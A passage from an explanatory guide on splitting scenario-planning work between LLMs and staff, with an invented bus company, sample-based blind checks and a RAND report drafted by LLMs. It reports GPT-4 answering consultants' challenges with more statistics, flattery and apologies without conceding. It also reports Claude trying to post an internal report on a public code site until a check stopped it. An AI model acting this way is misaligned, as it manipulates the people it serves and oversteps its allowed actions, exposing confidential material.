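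Anthropic was arguing for replacing manual approval, and the testers had less reason to be careful because they were not working on their own projects. But the decline within sessions should still concern anyone who plans to have staff approve 810 cross-impact scores one by one. Users rejected 39% of Claude's plans, compared with 3% of its individual requests. They may have both read the plans more closely and disagreed with them more often, but it still makes sense to ask people for a few substantial decisions instead of hundreds of small ones.

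Reviewers also anchor on the draft, so their own judgement moves towards it. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. The AI's estimate influenced their final answer almost as much as their own earlier one did. Their accuracy improved overall, but in about 7% of cases wrong advice from the AI overturned a correct judgement. The experts relied on the AI more under time pressure.

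Giving good advice about half the weight can be sensible, but a reviewer who has moved halfway towards the draft no longer provides an independent check on it. In an experiment in *Bias by Necessity* (2026), people anchored less on a figure if they read the background information first. The depot manager should therefore read the passenger counts before the LLM's projection.

Machine records can also be too long for people to read in the time they have. The transcripts of Ross and Ross's simulated panel exceed 250,000 words. Reading them at 250 words a minute would take about 17 hours, not including time to check any claims. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) argue in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that the volume of AI output may overwhelm human oversight long before it becomes too difficult for experts to understand.

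Questioning an LLM in the same conversation is a poor way to check its work. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes a study of 72 consultants who used GPT-4 to decide which of a company's brands deserved investment. When they challenged its answer, it responded with more supporting statistics, then apologies and flattery, but kept its conclusion. Newer models may concede more readily, but planners should still check facts outside the conversation.

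### Checks that work on samples

A small independent check can be more useful than approving all of the model's answers. The most direct method is blind scoring, in which people judge a random sample before they see the model's answers. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research that found people rely less on wrong advice if they decide before seeing it. But people like working this way less, according to *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), so managers may have to insist on it.

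The sample can be fairly small. If a share p of the model's scores is wrong, the chance that a random sample of n scores contains at least one error is about 1 - (1 - p)<sup>n</sup>. In a sample of 60, that chance is 95% if 5% of the scores are wrong, but only 45% if 1% are. A sample therefore shows whether errors are common but can miss a rare error that changes the scenarios, so planners also need to vary the scores.

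At least two people should score the sample, because experts disagree too. In *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026), two people judged 60 answers from an AI system without seeing the automatic verdicts. They agreed on 83.3% of the answers, but most answers were acceptable, so even two careless judges would have agreed often. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.36, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The automatic verdicts had a kappa of 0.17 with one person's verdicts and 0 with the other's.

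Repeating the same prompt in separate conversations takes little effort and shows where an LLM's scores are unstable. If it scores the same influence +2, 0 and -1 in three conversations, a person should decide the score. Consistent scores are less informative, because a model can repeat the same mistake every time.

A second model can catch some of those mistakes. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested this on 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts with 150 planted errors. Two reviews by the model that had written the material found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by another company's model found 56.7%. The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the second model may have helped because it was a good reviewer rather than because it was different. A small, cheap model was no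 better than the original.

Agreement between two models is also weaker evidence than it seems. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models share more of their errors, as do models from the same developer. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors, but only from 0.36 to 0.26 in one test.

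Planners should not show the second model the first one's verdict. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) gave eight models random low scores, presented as earlier ratings of the same text. Seven then rated the text lower, and a warning to ignore the earlier scores did not reduce the effect. A long account of the first model's reasoning can have the opposite effect and lead the second model to reject correct work, as some LLMs did in *Beyond Accuracy* (2026). Planners should therefore give the second model only the question, the sources and the answer.

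Somebody has to check factual claims against their sources. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested research reports written by 14 LLMs. In reports by the leading models, at least 94% of the links worked and more than 80% led to a relevant page, but the page supported only 39 to 77% of the claims. An LLM made these judgements and people reviewed only 50 to 100 of them, so the exact shares are uncertain. But a planner who only clicks on the links will usually find nothing wrong. As the limit on searches and other tool use rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6.

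### The bus company's allocation

At the invented bus company, the four questions have different answers for different steps. The directors write the first version of the object of investigation because an error in it would spread to every later step. Most small errors in the cross-impact table would change nothing, so the company supervises the models there and has staff set only the scores that determine which scenarios remain.

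| Step | Machine's part | People's part | Check | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Object of investigation | Criticises the directors' framing and suggests others | Each director writes a framing, and the board settles it | Each director corrects the combined draft separately | Nobody corrects anything |
| 2. Key factors | Collects documents, merges duplicates and shortlists 30 of 200 factors | Directors choose ten | Staff trace sources and read 20 random rejected factors | A rejected factor would change the board's choice |
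| 3. Projections | Drafts those that rest on published research | The depot manager writes those on crowding | Staff write their own for a sample before seeing the drafts | The full plan succeeds under every projection |
| 4. Cross-impact scores | Three models score all 810 influences | Staff set the scores that change the scenarios | Two people score 60 random influences blind | Their scores produce different scenarios |
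| 5. Forming scenarios | Software finds the consistent combinations | Planners choose two to four | A planner recalculates one combination by hand | The software rejects a future that staff find believable |
| 6. Elaboration | An LLM writes up each outline | Staff write the outlines and approve each story | A new reader names the main cause in each story | Two stories have the same cause |
| 7. Interpretation | Looks for consequences the directors missed | Directors work out the consequences first | The finance director recalculates the costs | The directors add nothing of their own to the LLM's list |
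| 8. Response | Tests the options and argues against the favourite | The board sets its priorities, then decides | The LLM repeats the test with altered figures | Its advice stays the same whatever the figures |

The company fully delegates only the calculation in step 5, because a planner can verify it exactly. Staff approve the machine's output one item at a time only in step 6, where there are at most four stories to read. If the blind scores in step 4 match the models' scores in several projects, the company can reduce the sample; otherwise, it can return more of the table to staff.

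### A report drafted by LLMs

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, RAND, April 2026) documents a similar division of work. The report reviews forecasts of when AI will be able to do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. LLMs wrote most of the text between October and December 2025, at first GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro and later Claude Opus 4.5.

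The lead researcher gave the models outlines and the main ideas. The team then decided what was relevant and which recommendations to put first, added recent publications, and sent drafts back for revision dozens of times. Three kinds of error kept recurring:

- Citations had the wrong year, attributed quotations to the wrong people, or referred to the wrong version of a paper or to papers that did not exist.
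- Drafts contained outdated facts, confused separate concepts or made sources sound more certain than they were.
- Sections repeated one another, used terms inconsistently or made claims without support.

Before publication, each of the four authors independently checked every reference, partly with the help of LLMs. This was a much stronger check than general approval of the text, because a person can look up each reference separately.

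The researchers believe AI let a small team produce a more comprehensive and rigorous report in less time. They may be right, but they did not report the hours they spent, count the errors or compare the result with a report written without AI. The project was also a review of published work, so it needed little of the unwritten knowledge that an organisation's own scenarios depend on. The project is most useful to planners as a list of errors to look for, although newer models may make fewer of them.

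### Confidentiality, disclosure and loss of skill

Some checks conflict with confidentiality. If the bus company sends its merger papers to a second developer's model, another outside company receives them. Removing the names may not help, since anyone in the region could recognise a neighbouring operator with a half-empty depot. The company could run the second model on its own computers, or leave the merger out of every step that does not need it, such as writing Samira's story.

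An AI agent can also disclose material by accident. Anthropic describes a case in which Claude failed to upload an internal report to the company's drive and tried to put it on a public code-sharing site instead, but an automatic check stopped it. Planners can avoid this risk by ensuring that an agent that handles confidential papers cannot publish anything.

Readers of the scenarios need to know what the machine did and what people checked. RAND names the models and their role at the front of its report. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) includes a completed checklist on how far the researchers automated each use of AI and who reviewed, edited or approved the output. *Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* (2026) also recommends recording the versions of models and instructions, after different LLM judges gave systematically different results. The bus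 company's note would tell the board much more than "reviewed by staff" if it said that three named models scored 810 influences in November 2026, that two employees scored 60 of them blind, and how many of their scores differed by two points or more.

People may lose the skills that these checks require. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers learned to use unfamiliar software. Those with AI help understood it less well and were worse at finding faults, and on average they were not significantly faster. Analysts who have never scored an influence themselves could have similar trouble spotting a bad score, although the experiments studied programming rather than scenario planning.

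Bodkin and colleagues propose audits in which the people responsible for a piece of work explain it to an independent examiner without using AI. If they cannot, the work stops until they can. Bodkin and colleagues wrote the proposal for AI laboratories and have not yet tested it, but the bus company could run a small version with very little effort. Before the board votes, a director could pick one scenario and ask the planner to explain, without notes from the LLM, why ridership rises in it and which scores would have to change for ridership to fall.
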